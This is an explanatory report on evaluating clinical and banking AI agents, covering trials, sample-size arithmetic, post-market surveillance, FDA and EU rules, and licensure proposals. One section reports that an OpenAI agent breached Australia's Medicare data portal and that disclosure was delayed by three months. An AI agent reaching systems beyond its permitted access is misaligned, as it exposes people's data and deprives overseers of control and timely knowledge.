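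Planted errors could measure how often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A clinic could likewise add 50 incorrect prescription renewals to the physicians' queue, with a block to keep them from reaching a pharmacy. If the physicians caught 40, the true catch rate would probably lie between about two-thirds and nine-tenths. That estimate is imprecise, but much better than assuming that physicians check every renewal they sign. The clinic should repeat the test as the agent improves, because reviewers who almost never see a mistake may stop looking for one.

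### The lack of outcome evidence in finance

Banks and payment companies have published much less than hospitals about what happens to people when an agent handles their case. NatWest's published test involved no real customers, and Mastercard and Santander reported a single payment.

The Swedish payments company Klarna has disclosed more than most. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, which can manage refunds and returns, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna produced these figures itself, without a randomised comparison, and they mostly measured the process. In 2025 its chief executive acknowledged that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, a problem barely visible in the early figures on speed, and Klarna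 began recruiting people for customer service again.

In 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a scheme for testing AI on real customers, with NatWest, Monzo and Santander in the first group. The scheme could eventually provide the evidence that finance lacks, but there appear to be no public results yet on whether customers were better or worse off. Live testing is a trial only if the firm keeps a comparison group. Without one, a bank might credit its agent for a fall in complaints that was caused by a drop in fraud that month.

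The bank could test the dispute agent in a straightforward randomised trial. The agent would handle eligible claims from a random half of customers, under a low payment limit, while analysts handled the rest. The bank would have to randomise customers instead of claims, because otherwise a fraudster whose claim went to an analyst could keep filing new ones until one went to the agent. It would then compare customer outcomes, losses and missed deadlines between the two groups.

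Both groups would keep their full legal rights. The bank would later investigate the same proportion of each group's claims, chosen at random, without telling the investigators who had decided each claim. Banks have an advantage over clinics because they handle large numbers of similar cases and because financial outcomes are better documented than health outcomes. Many already run randomised tests of web pages and marketing letters. Secrecy and competition probably explain the lack of published trials better than any technical difficulty.

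### The cost of certainty

Rare errors make trials expensive. To compare an error rate of *p*₁ in one group with *p*₂ in the other, a trial needs roughly this many cases in each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two true rates are the same. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

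| What the trial should detect | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| Serious errors rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| Serious errors rise from 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| Serious errors rise from 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 |
| Average blood pressure differs by 3 points | 390 |

The last figure uses the equivalent formula for averages and assumes that patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15 points. It is small because every patient's reading provides information, whereas in a trial of serious errors, about 99 cases in 100 have no serious error. A clinic could therefore use a fairly small trial to find out whether its renewal agent keeps blood pressure under control, but it would need a much larger one to find out whether the agent harms a few more people than the clinic's own staff do.

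The clinic may need only a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the agent is not much worse than staff. This design reduces the number of cases needed, but not by much. If the true rate of serious errors is 1% in both groups, ruling out an increase of half a percentage point still takes about 6,200 cases in each group.

Randomising clinicians instead of patients increases the number of patients a trial needs, because each clinician's patients tend to have similar results. Researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *r* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians. The Nairobi trial analysed about 91 patients per clinician. If *r* were just 0.01, a trial like that would need about 14,700 patients in each group instead of 7,700.

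A single clinic with 40 eligible requests a day would take about 18 months to collect 15,500 cases for the two groups. Ten such clinics working together could do it in eight weeks, and a vendor that sells the same agent to all ten is well placed to organise that cooperation.

### Models that change faster than trials

Developers replace their models every few months and many trials take years, so a result may describe a product that nobody uses by the time it appears. Agweyu and colleagues partly accept this objection. Their trial tested the May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and they ask readers to treat the result as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

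The trial's timeline suggests that the objection is weaker than it sounds. The researchers enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two more. They submitted the paper in December 2025, and the journal accepted it in June 2026, so most of the delay came after the last patient had finished. A clinic network that runs a trial for its own decision can act on the results as soon as it has analysed them.

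A trial can also continue when the model changes. The clinic keeps sending a random share of patients through the usual service and compares each version of the agent only with the patients who used that service in the same weeks. If the network handles 10,000 renewals a month and gives half to the agent, a version used for three months will handle 15,000 renewals, with another 15,000 for comparison. Those numbers are enough to detect a rise in serious errors from 1% to 1.5%. A small hospital couldn't do this alone and would have to rely on the vendor's trial or join a group.

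Another option is to keep the most important parts of the system unchanged. When the FDA cleared UpDoc, it also accepted a plan for later changes, such as adding languages, insulin brands and ways to enter a reading. UpDoc can make these changes if they pass every planned test and leave the basic dosing logic unchanged. The FDA's summary does not list replacing the language model among these changes. Keeping the dosing logic fixed works for UpDoc because its model doesn't choose the dose. The renewal agent's model chooses which records to read and whether to refer the patient, so a new model could change the treatment.

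A clinic could instead replay the same old cases with the new version and assume that the trial result still holds if the agent behaves the same way. This is reasonable for technical faults, such as reading the wrong kidney test. It is less convincing for an agent that talks to patients, because Bean and colleagues found that neither benchmarks nor simulated users predicted how well people would do when using the models.

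Many of the problems found in trials will also persist when models change. Clinicians acted on only part of a good alert, people left out important symptoms, and patients with infections may have recovered whatever the clinician did. A better model might ask about the missing symptoms, in which case old results would underrate it, but its developer would need another study with real people to show that. If a model changes every few months, a clinic has reason to run shorter trials more often and to keep watching for rare harms after release, since even a trial with 7,700 cases in each group could miss them.

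## Surveillance after release

A renewal agent that seriously harms one patient in 10,000 could pass every test and trial that a clinic can afford. The clinic would then have to discover the problem through post-market surveillance. US device law relies mostly on passive surveillance, which depends on people reporting problems, rather than active surveillance, which involves looking for them.

### Who has to report a problem

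Manufacturers and hospitals in the United States send reports of device problems to the FDA, which publishes most of them in a database long known as MAUDE. Patients and doctors can also submit reports. Doctors' offices have no duty to report, so a small clinic whose renewal agent harmed someone would not legally have to tell anyone. The rules also cover only medical devices. If Doctronic's executives are right that their agent is part of medical practice, nobody would have to report its errors to the FDA, although the company's agreement with Utah requires it to tell the state about harm it learns of.

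A report does not automatically lead to a recall, and companies start nearly all recalls themselves. Suppose a hospital tells the vendor that a patient arrived with dangerously high potassium after an automatic renewal. The vendor reads the trace and finds that the agent misread the units on one laboratory's results. If the vendor corrects the software to reduce a risk to health, it must tell the FDA within ten working days. The FDA then puts the recall in one of three classes, and Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. A software recall often consists of an update or a warning, which does not help patients who already have the wrong tablets unless someone traces those patients.

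European device law requires more active surveillance. Manufacturers must have a plan for collecting data throughout a product's life, and they must follow up clinical results after release or justify not doing so. For higher-risk devices, they must update a safety report at least once a year. They must also report a significant rise in minor incidents, which could expose an agent that makes many small mistakes. Incident reports go to national authorities because the incident section of the EU's common database was not among those that became compulsory in May 2026.

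The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. The provider must design the system to keep logs and monitor it after release. The hospital must monitor the system's performance, keep the logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. Because device law already covers injuries, the Act's incident reports for medical devices concern only breaches of fundamental rights. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 August 2028.

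The logs may be the most useful addition for agents, since without them nobody can tell whether the agent skipped the kidney test or misread the result. But six months is short for blood pressure tablets, because kidney damage can take longer to show.

Banks have to report some incidents much faster than device makers do:

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
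| US device rules | Hospital | Deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, serious injuries to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| EU device rules | Manufacturer | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious public health threat |
| US bank rules | Bank | Computer incidents that materially disrupt its business | 36 hours after the bank decides that one has occurred |
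| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Bank | Major technology incidents | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and 24 hours after noticing it |

The bank incident-reporting rules are designed for outages and attacks. If a dispute agent left 300 honest customers waiting past their legal deadlines, the bank would probably not have to file a report under either set, because its systems would still be running normally. The bank's ongoing monitoring should find the delays, but the main US guidance on that monitoring, SR 26-2, does not cover agents.

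### Reports and recalls of AI devices

In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices filed with the FDA between 2010 and 2023. They linked the reports to a set of 823 cleared devices, but a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The other devices may have been very safe, few hospitals may have used them, or doctors may not have recognised a wrong output as something to report.

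Even when a report exists, it may not show what went wrong. Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices for a 2024 paper in the same journal. They judged that 108 might involve the AI, but 148 contained too little information to tell. For example, if a report records only that a scanner gave a poor result, the cause could be a broken sensor, a bad model or a patient who moved.

Lyell and colleagues' 2023 analysis of 266 safety events, in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, shows the difference between technical and clinical evidence more directly. Only about 7% of the events came from how people used the device, but these were roughly four times as likely to involve harm as those caused by faults in the device. A developer that tested only whether its software worked would have missed them.

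Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 (about 6%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

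That link does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, possibly because their products were in more hospitals and had more users to find faults. Recalls also partly reflect how hard a company looks for problems. Still, a study in real clinical care before release has a good chance of finding the kind of faults that appear within months afterward.

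### Why rare harms stay hidden

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, one in 10,000 does serious harm, and people report 5% of the harm. On average, ten people are harmed and half a report arrives:

100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.5

The chance of no report is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, in which case the vendor could truthfully advertise 100,000 actions without a reported injury. The chance of at least one report would reach 95% only after about 600,000 actions, by which time the agent would have harmed about 60 people.

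A reporting rate of 5% may be too high. The US General Accounting Office estimated in 1986 that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Hospitals had no legal duty to report then, so the rate may be higher today. At a 1% reporting rate, the chance of no report after 100,000 actions would be about 90%.

Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. In a 2025 *BMJ* study of more than 4 million reports from manufacturers to the FDA, Everhart and colleagues found that about 71% met the 30-day deadline. Some of the rest lacked a usable date, so they may not all have been late.

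A single report would also be weak evidence, because high potassium has many causes, including kidney disease and other drugs, and the doctor who treats it may not know that software renewed the tablets. Banks can detect some errors more easily because customers usually notice missing money. If customers reported 60% of such errors, the same 100,000 actions would produce six reports on average, and almost certainly at least one. But customers who receive money they were not owed have little reason to complain, so a bank that relied on complaints would learn mainly about errors in its own favour.

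### Looking for problems

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper lists three active methods, each of which finds different faults: retesting the device at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of its real cases, and watching for gradual changes in performance.

Repeated testing runs the agent on the same cases it passed before release. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes this as checking the device against the thresholds set before release. Innolitics has proposed running the tests every night, partly to detect when a cloud supplier changes a model without notice. The method is cheap and quickly finds changes in the agent. It cannot find changes in the patients because the test cases stay the same, so the clinic should add new cases from recent work.

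Reviewing real cases works better for finding faults that nobody foresaw, but finding rare ones by random sampling takes a lot of clinicians' time. If clinicians check 10,000 of the 100,000 renewals, they will find one harmful case on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. At five minutes each, the checks take more than 800 hours. If half of the harmful cases are among the 1% of patients with kidney disease, reviewing all 1,000 of their renewals would find five on average, while a random sample of 1,000 would contain an average of 0.1. The clinic could also search hospital records for anyone admitted with high potassium within a month of a renewal. It should still review a small random sample, because a targeted search finds only the kinds of harm the clinic already suspects.

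At a 2024 meeting, the FDA's digital health advisers suggested reviewing transcripts, sending errors to the manufacturer and keeping a central database of errors, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA now also asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring. Such agents could read every trace, which people can't, but a supervising agent built on the same model as the renewal agent may miss the same problems, so clinicians would need to check a sample of the cases it passes.

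### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual loss of performance as conditions diverge from those in which the system was tested. Digital Health Insights attributes it to changes in patients, data or the parts of the model. For example, a laboratory might start reporting potassium in a new format, or doctors might adopt a drug that the interaction checker doesn't list. FDA quality rules require new checks when a device's design changes after release, but Lenz points out that a generative AI device can drift without any discrete change to trigger them.

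The simplest signal is a change in what the agent does. Suppose a clinic's agent handles 200 requests a week and normally refers 28% of them. The weekly rate will vary by chance, but it will nearly always stay between about 18% and 38%. If a fault lowers the true rate to 20%, the weekly rate will fall below that range only about one week in four. A vendor that pools data from ten similar clinics, with 2,000 requests a week in total, would almost certainly see the drop in the first week.

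A change in the referral rate is only a reason to investigate, because the agent may be missing dangerous cases or healthier patients may have joined the clinic. A worse problem is that the agent can start referring the wrong patients while the rate stays at 28%. Detecting this requires comparing its decisions with kidney tests, hospital admissions or an expert's view, which take time to obtain.

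Surveillance costs money, so it makes sense to concentrate it where the risk is greatest. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes extra monitoring for AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, with ordinary safety rules for the rest. An agent that sends prescriptions would meet both criteria, though one that books appointments might not.

### When the supplier changes the model

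Most companies that sell agents rent the language model from another company, which may alter or retire it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US regulators review a device at one point in time and assume it will stay largely the same. Later changes generally require another submission. That works for a metal implant, but a model supplier may release several versions a year.

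A clinic's first protection is a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any change. Covington reports that the FDA is asking device makers about both contracts and technical controls for detecting updates. One such control could be to rerun old cases every night to detect changes the supplier considers too small to mention. A fixed version will not be available forever, so the clinic eventually has to test a replacement or lose the service.

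The FDA has proposed a voluntary file in which developers could confidentially describe a model's training data and weaknesses, along with their commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. According to Innolitics, the agency concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Buyers could provide that incentive by preferring models that come with such a file.

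For changes that a company can foresee, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, as it did for UpDoc. The plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass, and their effect on benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider set them out in advance.

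For the renewal agent, a plan might allow a new model version only if:

- it passes all the old cases involving pregnancy, high potassium or missing tests
- it runs in shadow on 3,000 live requests without a serious error
- it starts with 5% of patients, and the clinic can switch back to the old version within an hour

The plan should also name who can order the switch. Predicting which tests will matter for a model that does not exist yet is harder than writing the plan, because a new version might have a weakness that none of the old test cases covers. The plan therefore reduces the risk from an update but does not make the new version equivalent to the old one. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls on changes, from keeping internal records to waiting for the agency's permission.

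One update can also affect many organisations at once. Stein warns that a problematic update to a widely used model could cause correlated failures across financial systems. Suppose 200 banks use dispute agents built on the same model, and each caps its agent's credits at $1,250 a day. A faulty update could cost each bank up to $1,250 on the first day, which might not look alarming, but together the banks could lose $250,000. A supervisor would see the pattern only if the banks reported it or if somebody tracked which models and tools they used. Stein's method of tracking agents' tools, which was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, covers public tools, so it would miss a bank's private connections.

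### Less evidence before release, more after

In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asked whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring. For instance, it might let a company release an agent after a shadow run instead of a trial if the company agreed to test the agent every month and have clinicians review a share of its cases.

Innolitics makes the strongest case for shifting effort from studies before release to monitoring afterward, which it argues would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence. A study before release measures one version of a product in one population, and the company has to pay for it before the product earns anything. Monitoring covers later versions and patients, and can find failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers and has lobbied for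 this change since 2024, but its point about the narrow scope of studies before release is sound.

It is also impossible to test in advance every request a language model might receive. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA makes this point about its traditional method, which relies on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. If Utah's agent does help people stay on their medicines, delaying it for a trial would also leave some patients without tablets.

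One objection to replacing a trial with monitoring is that the first patients bear the uncertainty that the company has avoided paying to reduce, and they may not know it. Another is that monitoring can count wrong prescriptions but, like Utah's pilot, usually has no comparison group to show a benefit. Without a trial, clinical validity could therefore never be established.

A regulator may also find it hard to withdraw a product that is already in use. In 2011, for example, the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the maker ran another trial. The results, published in 2019, showed no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until April 2023. Software is easier to withdraw than a drug, unless the hospital no longer has the staff who used to do the work.

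The FDA may be unable or unwilling to enforce its side of the trade. Lenz notes that the agency offered a similar trade for some other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to use it, and that the new monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. The trade would be easier to defend if the pass marks were fixed before release and permission expired automatically unless the company delivered the promised evidence. Keeping a random share of patients in the usual service would also allow the monitoring to measure benefit.

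### What the comments asked for

The FDA stopped taking comments on 19 October 2026. More than 500 arrived, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement was about who should do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to answer for their tools' safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is fair for the software itself, but the developer of a renewal agent rarely sees a patient's later blood tests, so it can't monitor outcomes unless the hospital shares the results.

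Business groups were more concerned about the burden. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts that monitoring after release should depend on risk, but opposes sharp category lines that would impose very different duties on similar products. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow running would provide enough evidence to support a review. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* likewise calls for risk-based oversight.

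Agreement on monitoring could be hard to reach. An earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, in late 2025, drew more than 100 comments, MedTech Dive reported. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. The American Hospital Association suggested that monitoring plans could help streamline clearance, according to 24x7, which is close to the trade the FDA later raised.

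If the FDA asked for less evidence before release and also followed the device companies' 2025 advice to add no new monitoring requirements, more monitoring would not make up for the missing evidence. It is also unclear who would do the extra monitoring. CTA, a technology trade association, told the FDA that few established protocols determine who should monitor generative AI tools after deployment, or how. According to MedTech Dive, the agency's starting point is to make manufacturers responsible, with possible roles for clinicians, institutions and payers.

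### The Medicare portal breach

Monitoring by one organisation helps others only if that organisation shares what it finds. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

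For about three months, the government could not use what OpenAI knew to investigate or warn anyone. Privacy laws would not necessarily solve this. In Europe, for example, the organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, but it may not learn of the breach if the only clear record is in another company's trace.

A similar delay with a clinical agent could affect many patients. If a clinic's agent handled 40 requests a day and recommended renewals at Doctronic's rate of 72%, it would send about 1,900 renewals in three months. If the vendor knew of a fault but didn't tell the clinic, the clinic would keep sending renewals. The FDA may depend on companies in the same way. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency might end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

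A hospital or bank can reduce this dependence by keeping its own copy of every trace and its own log of access to records and accounts. Its contract can require the vendor to disclose serious faults within, say, 24 hours, including faults found at other customers. Organisations like the Australian government can't count on having a contract with the operator of every agent that reaches their systems, so they need ordinary security that detects intruders of any kind, and a law that obliges the operator to tell them.

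### Which failures monitoring catches in time

The damage from a fault before anyone stops it depends on how often the agent acts, how often the fault does harm, and how long detection and response take:

expected harm = cases per day × harm per case × days until the fault stops

Monitoring reduces only the last of these. Knight Capital's faulty software did its damage within an hour, so a daily check would have been useless there. But a daily check is frequent enough for many errors made by a dispute agent with a low payment limit.

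| Failure | Where it shows up | Likely time to find it | Caught in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent credits one claim twice | The bank's daily comparison of claims and payments | One day | Usually, since the bank can often recover the money |
| The interaction checker returns empty lists | An alert on unusual tool results | Minutes or hours | Yes, if someone set up the alert and responds to it |
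| A new model refers too few patients | Nightly tests and the referral rate | One day to several weeks | Often, especially if the vendor pools its data |
| Fraudsters file many small claims | Links between accounts and merchants | Days or weeks | Partly, and the payment limit caps the loss |
| Referred patients give up and stop taking their tablets | Pharmacy records | Months | Only if the clinic follows patients after referral |
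| One renewal in 10,000 causes serious harm | Hospital records from many clinics | Months or years | Not for the first patients |

At 29 renewals a day, a single clinic would take nearly a year and a half to reach 10,000, and it could easily pass that number without seeing the harm. A vendor with 100 such clinics would get there in less than four working days, but would still need patients' hospital records to detect any harm. Conventional code that blocks any renewal without a recent kidney test can protect patients starting with the first renewal.

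## How much evidence for how much risk

An agent that books appointments doesn't need a randomised trial, but one that starts patients on blood thinners needs more than a shadow run before it goes live. Most agents fall between these two, and no regulator has settled how much evidence each should have. The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 is the most detailed attempt so far to work this out. It is neither guidance nor policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

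### The FDA's grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is the activity, which runs from giving information to acting alone. The other is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. The OCC sorts banks' uses of AI by similar criteria, so the activity axis fits the dispute agent too:

| Activity | Blood pressure agent | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
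| Non-directive information | Shows the latest kidney test | Shows the customer's past payments to the merchant |
| Action-directing information | Tells the patient to see a doctor | Tells the analyst to credit the claim |
| Action under supervision | Prepares a renewal for a clinician to sign | Prepares a credit for an analyst to approve |
| Autonomous action | Sends the renewal | Pays the credit |

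Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries little risk, but advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit carries a lot, although both only provide information. An agent that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The renewal agent would rank as highly autonomous, probably with moderately serious consequences. Most mistaken renewals do no harm, but one that leads to dangerously high potassium can stop the heart. The clinic could reduce the likely consequences by excluding patients with kidney disease.

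Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive. The FDA also suggests that an output may be riskier when it goes to a patient, who usually can't check it, than when it goes to a doctor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to treating every patient-facing tool as high-risk, and contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future visit with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, and the FDA's wording seems to allow it.

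Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Human review lowers that probability only if reviewers catch errors, but an agent whose reviewers catch just 10% of errors would still count as supervised on the grid. Placing agents by the share of errors their reviewers catch would make more sense.

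According to Covington, the FDA doesn't say what evidence it would expect in each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device. The Chamber says manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It also worries that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design devices to fit the boundaries rather than to address the risk. For example, a vendor might add an approval button that nobody has time to use properly. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, since the FDA's main guidance on AI devices came years after its first discussion paper in 2019.

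### Assessing software somewhat like a clinician

Nobody can test an agent on everything a patient might say, so the FDA looks to medical education for a model, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Medical schools examine students on a sample of cases and then supervise them. The FDA would start with tests of the configured device, covering up to ten elements, followed by what it calls clinical confirmation. The FDA lists five types of study, in rising order of rigour.

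| Study type | How it works | What it could show about the renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device handles past cases, plus synthetic ones where real data are scarce | Whether its decisions are sound on old records |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs on live cases, and its outputs stay hidden from care | Whether it also copes with live data |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Whether it asks about ibuprofen when the patient doesn't mention it |
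| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its handling of real cases, blinded or not | Whether experts consider its decisions safe |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients forward, sometimes in a randomised trial | Whether patients keep their blood pressure under control |

Only a prospective study can establish clinical validity in the broad sense, because the other four examine what the agent decides or says. A company that had completed only a shadow run could still call its agent "clinically confirmed", which is as ambiguous as "clinically validated". The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. That is reasonable for a function with limited consequences, as long as the company doesn't claim a benefit to patients.

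The ranking is also a rough guide. A blinded shadow run on 5,000 cases may provide better evidence about wrong doses than a prospective study of 30 patients. Tests with actors can show how an agent handles conversation, but not how often real records lack a kidney test. A clinic should choose a study that tests the claim it needs to check, and not assume that a higher-ranked study provides all the evidence that lower-ranked ones would.

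### How good is good enough

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that, for many devices, the FDA suggests comparing performance with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Matching a panel is harder than matching a typical busy doctor, because a panel has time to discuss a case and can correct one member's oversight.

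The median can also differ from the average. Suppose nine of a clinic's ten prescribers make 2 serious errors per 1,000 renewals and the tenth makes 22. The median is 2, but the average is 4. If an agent took over all the renewals, it would halve the clinic's errors by matching the median. If it matched the average, the total would stay the same and the agent would be worse than nine of the ten prescribers.

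Clinics rarely know their serious error rates, and measuring them is expensive. If staff and the agent each make 2 serious errors per 1,000 renewals, a trial needs about 31,000 renewals in each group to rule out that the agent makes more than 3 per 1,000. Comparing an agent with the median clinician is more practical for common outcomes, such as whether it asks the right questions, than for rare errors.

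According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would receive without it, including a delayed appointment or no care at all. A patient who would otherwise go six weeks without tablets might benefit from an agent that makes slightly more errors than a doctor. But a regulator that accepted this argument everywhere could end up approving worse agents for places with fewer doctors. A time limit on the permission would help, because a hospital that had since hired a doctor would have to justify the lower standard again.

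When a clinician works with the device, the FDA would consider measuring how well the two perform together. This is sensible because people in trials have often ignored good advice or followed bad advice. Evidence from the supervised stage therefore doesn't automatically apply once the clinician is no longer involved.

### Adaptive pathways and licences

The FDA's approach draws on several proposals for regulating clinical AI differently from ordinary devices. Freyer and colleagues, in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (2025), argue that device rules, which suit static products with narrow tasks, are a poor fit for agents with a broad scope. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) outlines their proposals for the short, medium and long term. In the short term, regulators could choose not to enforce some requirements, or could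 class certain systems as something other than medical devices. In the medium term, companies could volunteer for an alternative pathway, in which regulators would keep adjusting their oversight using data from real use. A company that misbehaved would have to return to the ordinary pathway. In the long term, agents would earn autonomy through structured training, as doctors do.

Freyer and colleagues consider the medium-term pathway the most realistic. They think regulatory sandboxes, which are small supervised schemes like Utah's, take too much of regulators' time to work on a large scale. The FDA's TEMPO pilot already has some features of an adaptive pathway. It exempts companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect real-world data. According to MedTech Dive, the pilot includes Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Whether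 such a pathway protects patients depends largely on what the regulator does when the data are bad or late.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel go further in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). They would license agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman described the process in an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania:

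1. The agent scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams.
2. It works in a clinic for a supervised period, and clinicians review a set number of its cases.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps without prescribing.
4. The licence expires after one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

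A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would run the system. Hospitals would still have to check that the agent works on their own patients, and Bergman cites the Epic sepsis model as the reason.

The FDA also cites a 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* article by Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal as an influence. In 2024 they argued in *NEJM AI* that regulators should treat clinical generative AI less like a device and more like a clinician, with required training, tests, supervision and periodic reassessment.

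An earlier proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues would divide oversight differently. The FDA would keep its role before release, selected health systems would supervise an AI "residency", and state medical boards would handle discipline, according to Penn LDI. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for an agent with a restricted licence or a high-risk function, while developers would become liable as a lower-risk agent gained autonomy. An editorial by Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls the idea "a clever thought experiment".

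States could also issue licences. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, separates informational from autonomous roles and preventive from critical conditions, which roughly matches the FDA's two axes. It also includes a finding that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners. Protectionism is a risk when a profession regulates its competitors, but legislators would need to prevent companies from using this finding to challenge ordinary safety requirements.

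### Objections to these proposals

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and fear confusion between regulators. Lenz has doubts about monitoring but thinks the proposals for design and testing before release fit existing processes. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to pass a statute that also binds the states. That would settle the matter, but it could take years, and Utah is already issuing permissions. In the meantime, a hospital can require the same evidence in its contract with the vendor.

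**Acceptance criteria.** Lenz's most serious criticism is that the FDA doesn't explain how a company should derive a pass mark for a device whose outputs vary. Comparison with clinicians provides only part of an answer. A clinic could instead work backwards from the harm it is prepared to accept:

highest acceptable error rate = acceptable injuries per renewal ÷ share of serious errors that cause injury

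If the clinic accepts one serious injury in 50,000 renewals, and one serious error in 50 causes an injury, the agent may make at most one serious error in 1,000 renewals. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 3,000 renewals without a serious error. If one error in ten causes an injury, the limit falls to one in 5,000, and the clinic needs 15,000 renewals without a serious error. The method still relies on guesses, but it lets other people see and challenge them.

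Lenz also points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers call verification and validation. The new labels may cause confusion in companies' quality records, but the familiar methods are an advantage because regulators and statisticians already know how to judge a shadow run or a trial. Granting autonomy in stages is less familiar, though Utah is already trying it.

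ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that regulating AI throughout its life raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market. The concern is reasonable, because a fixed review cost is higher per renewal for a small vendor. If two doctors each spend five minutes on each of 4,740 renewals, at $150 an hour, the review costs about $118,500. That is about 12 cents a renewal for a vendor that handles a million a year and almost $6 for one that handles 20,000.

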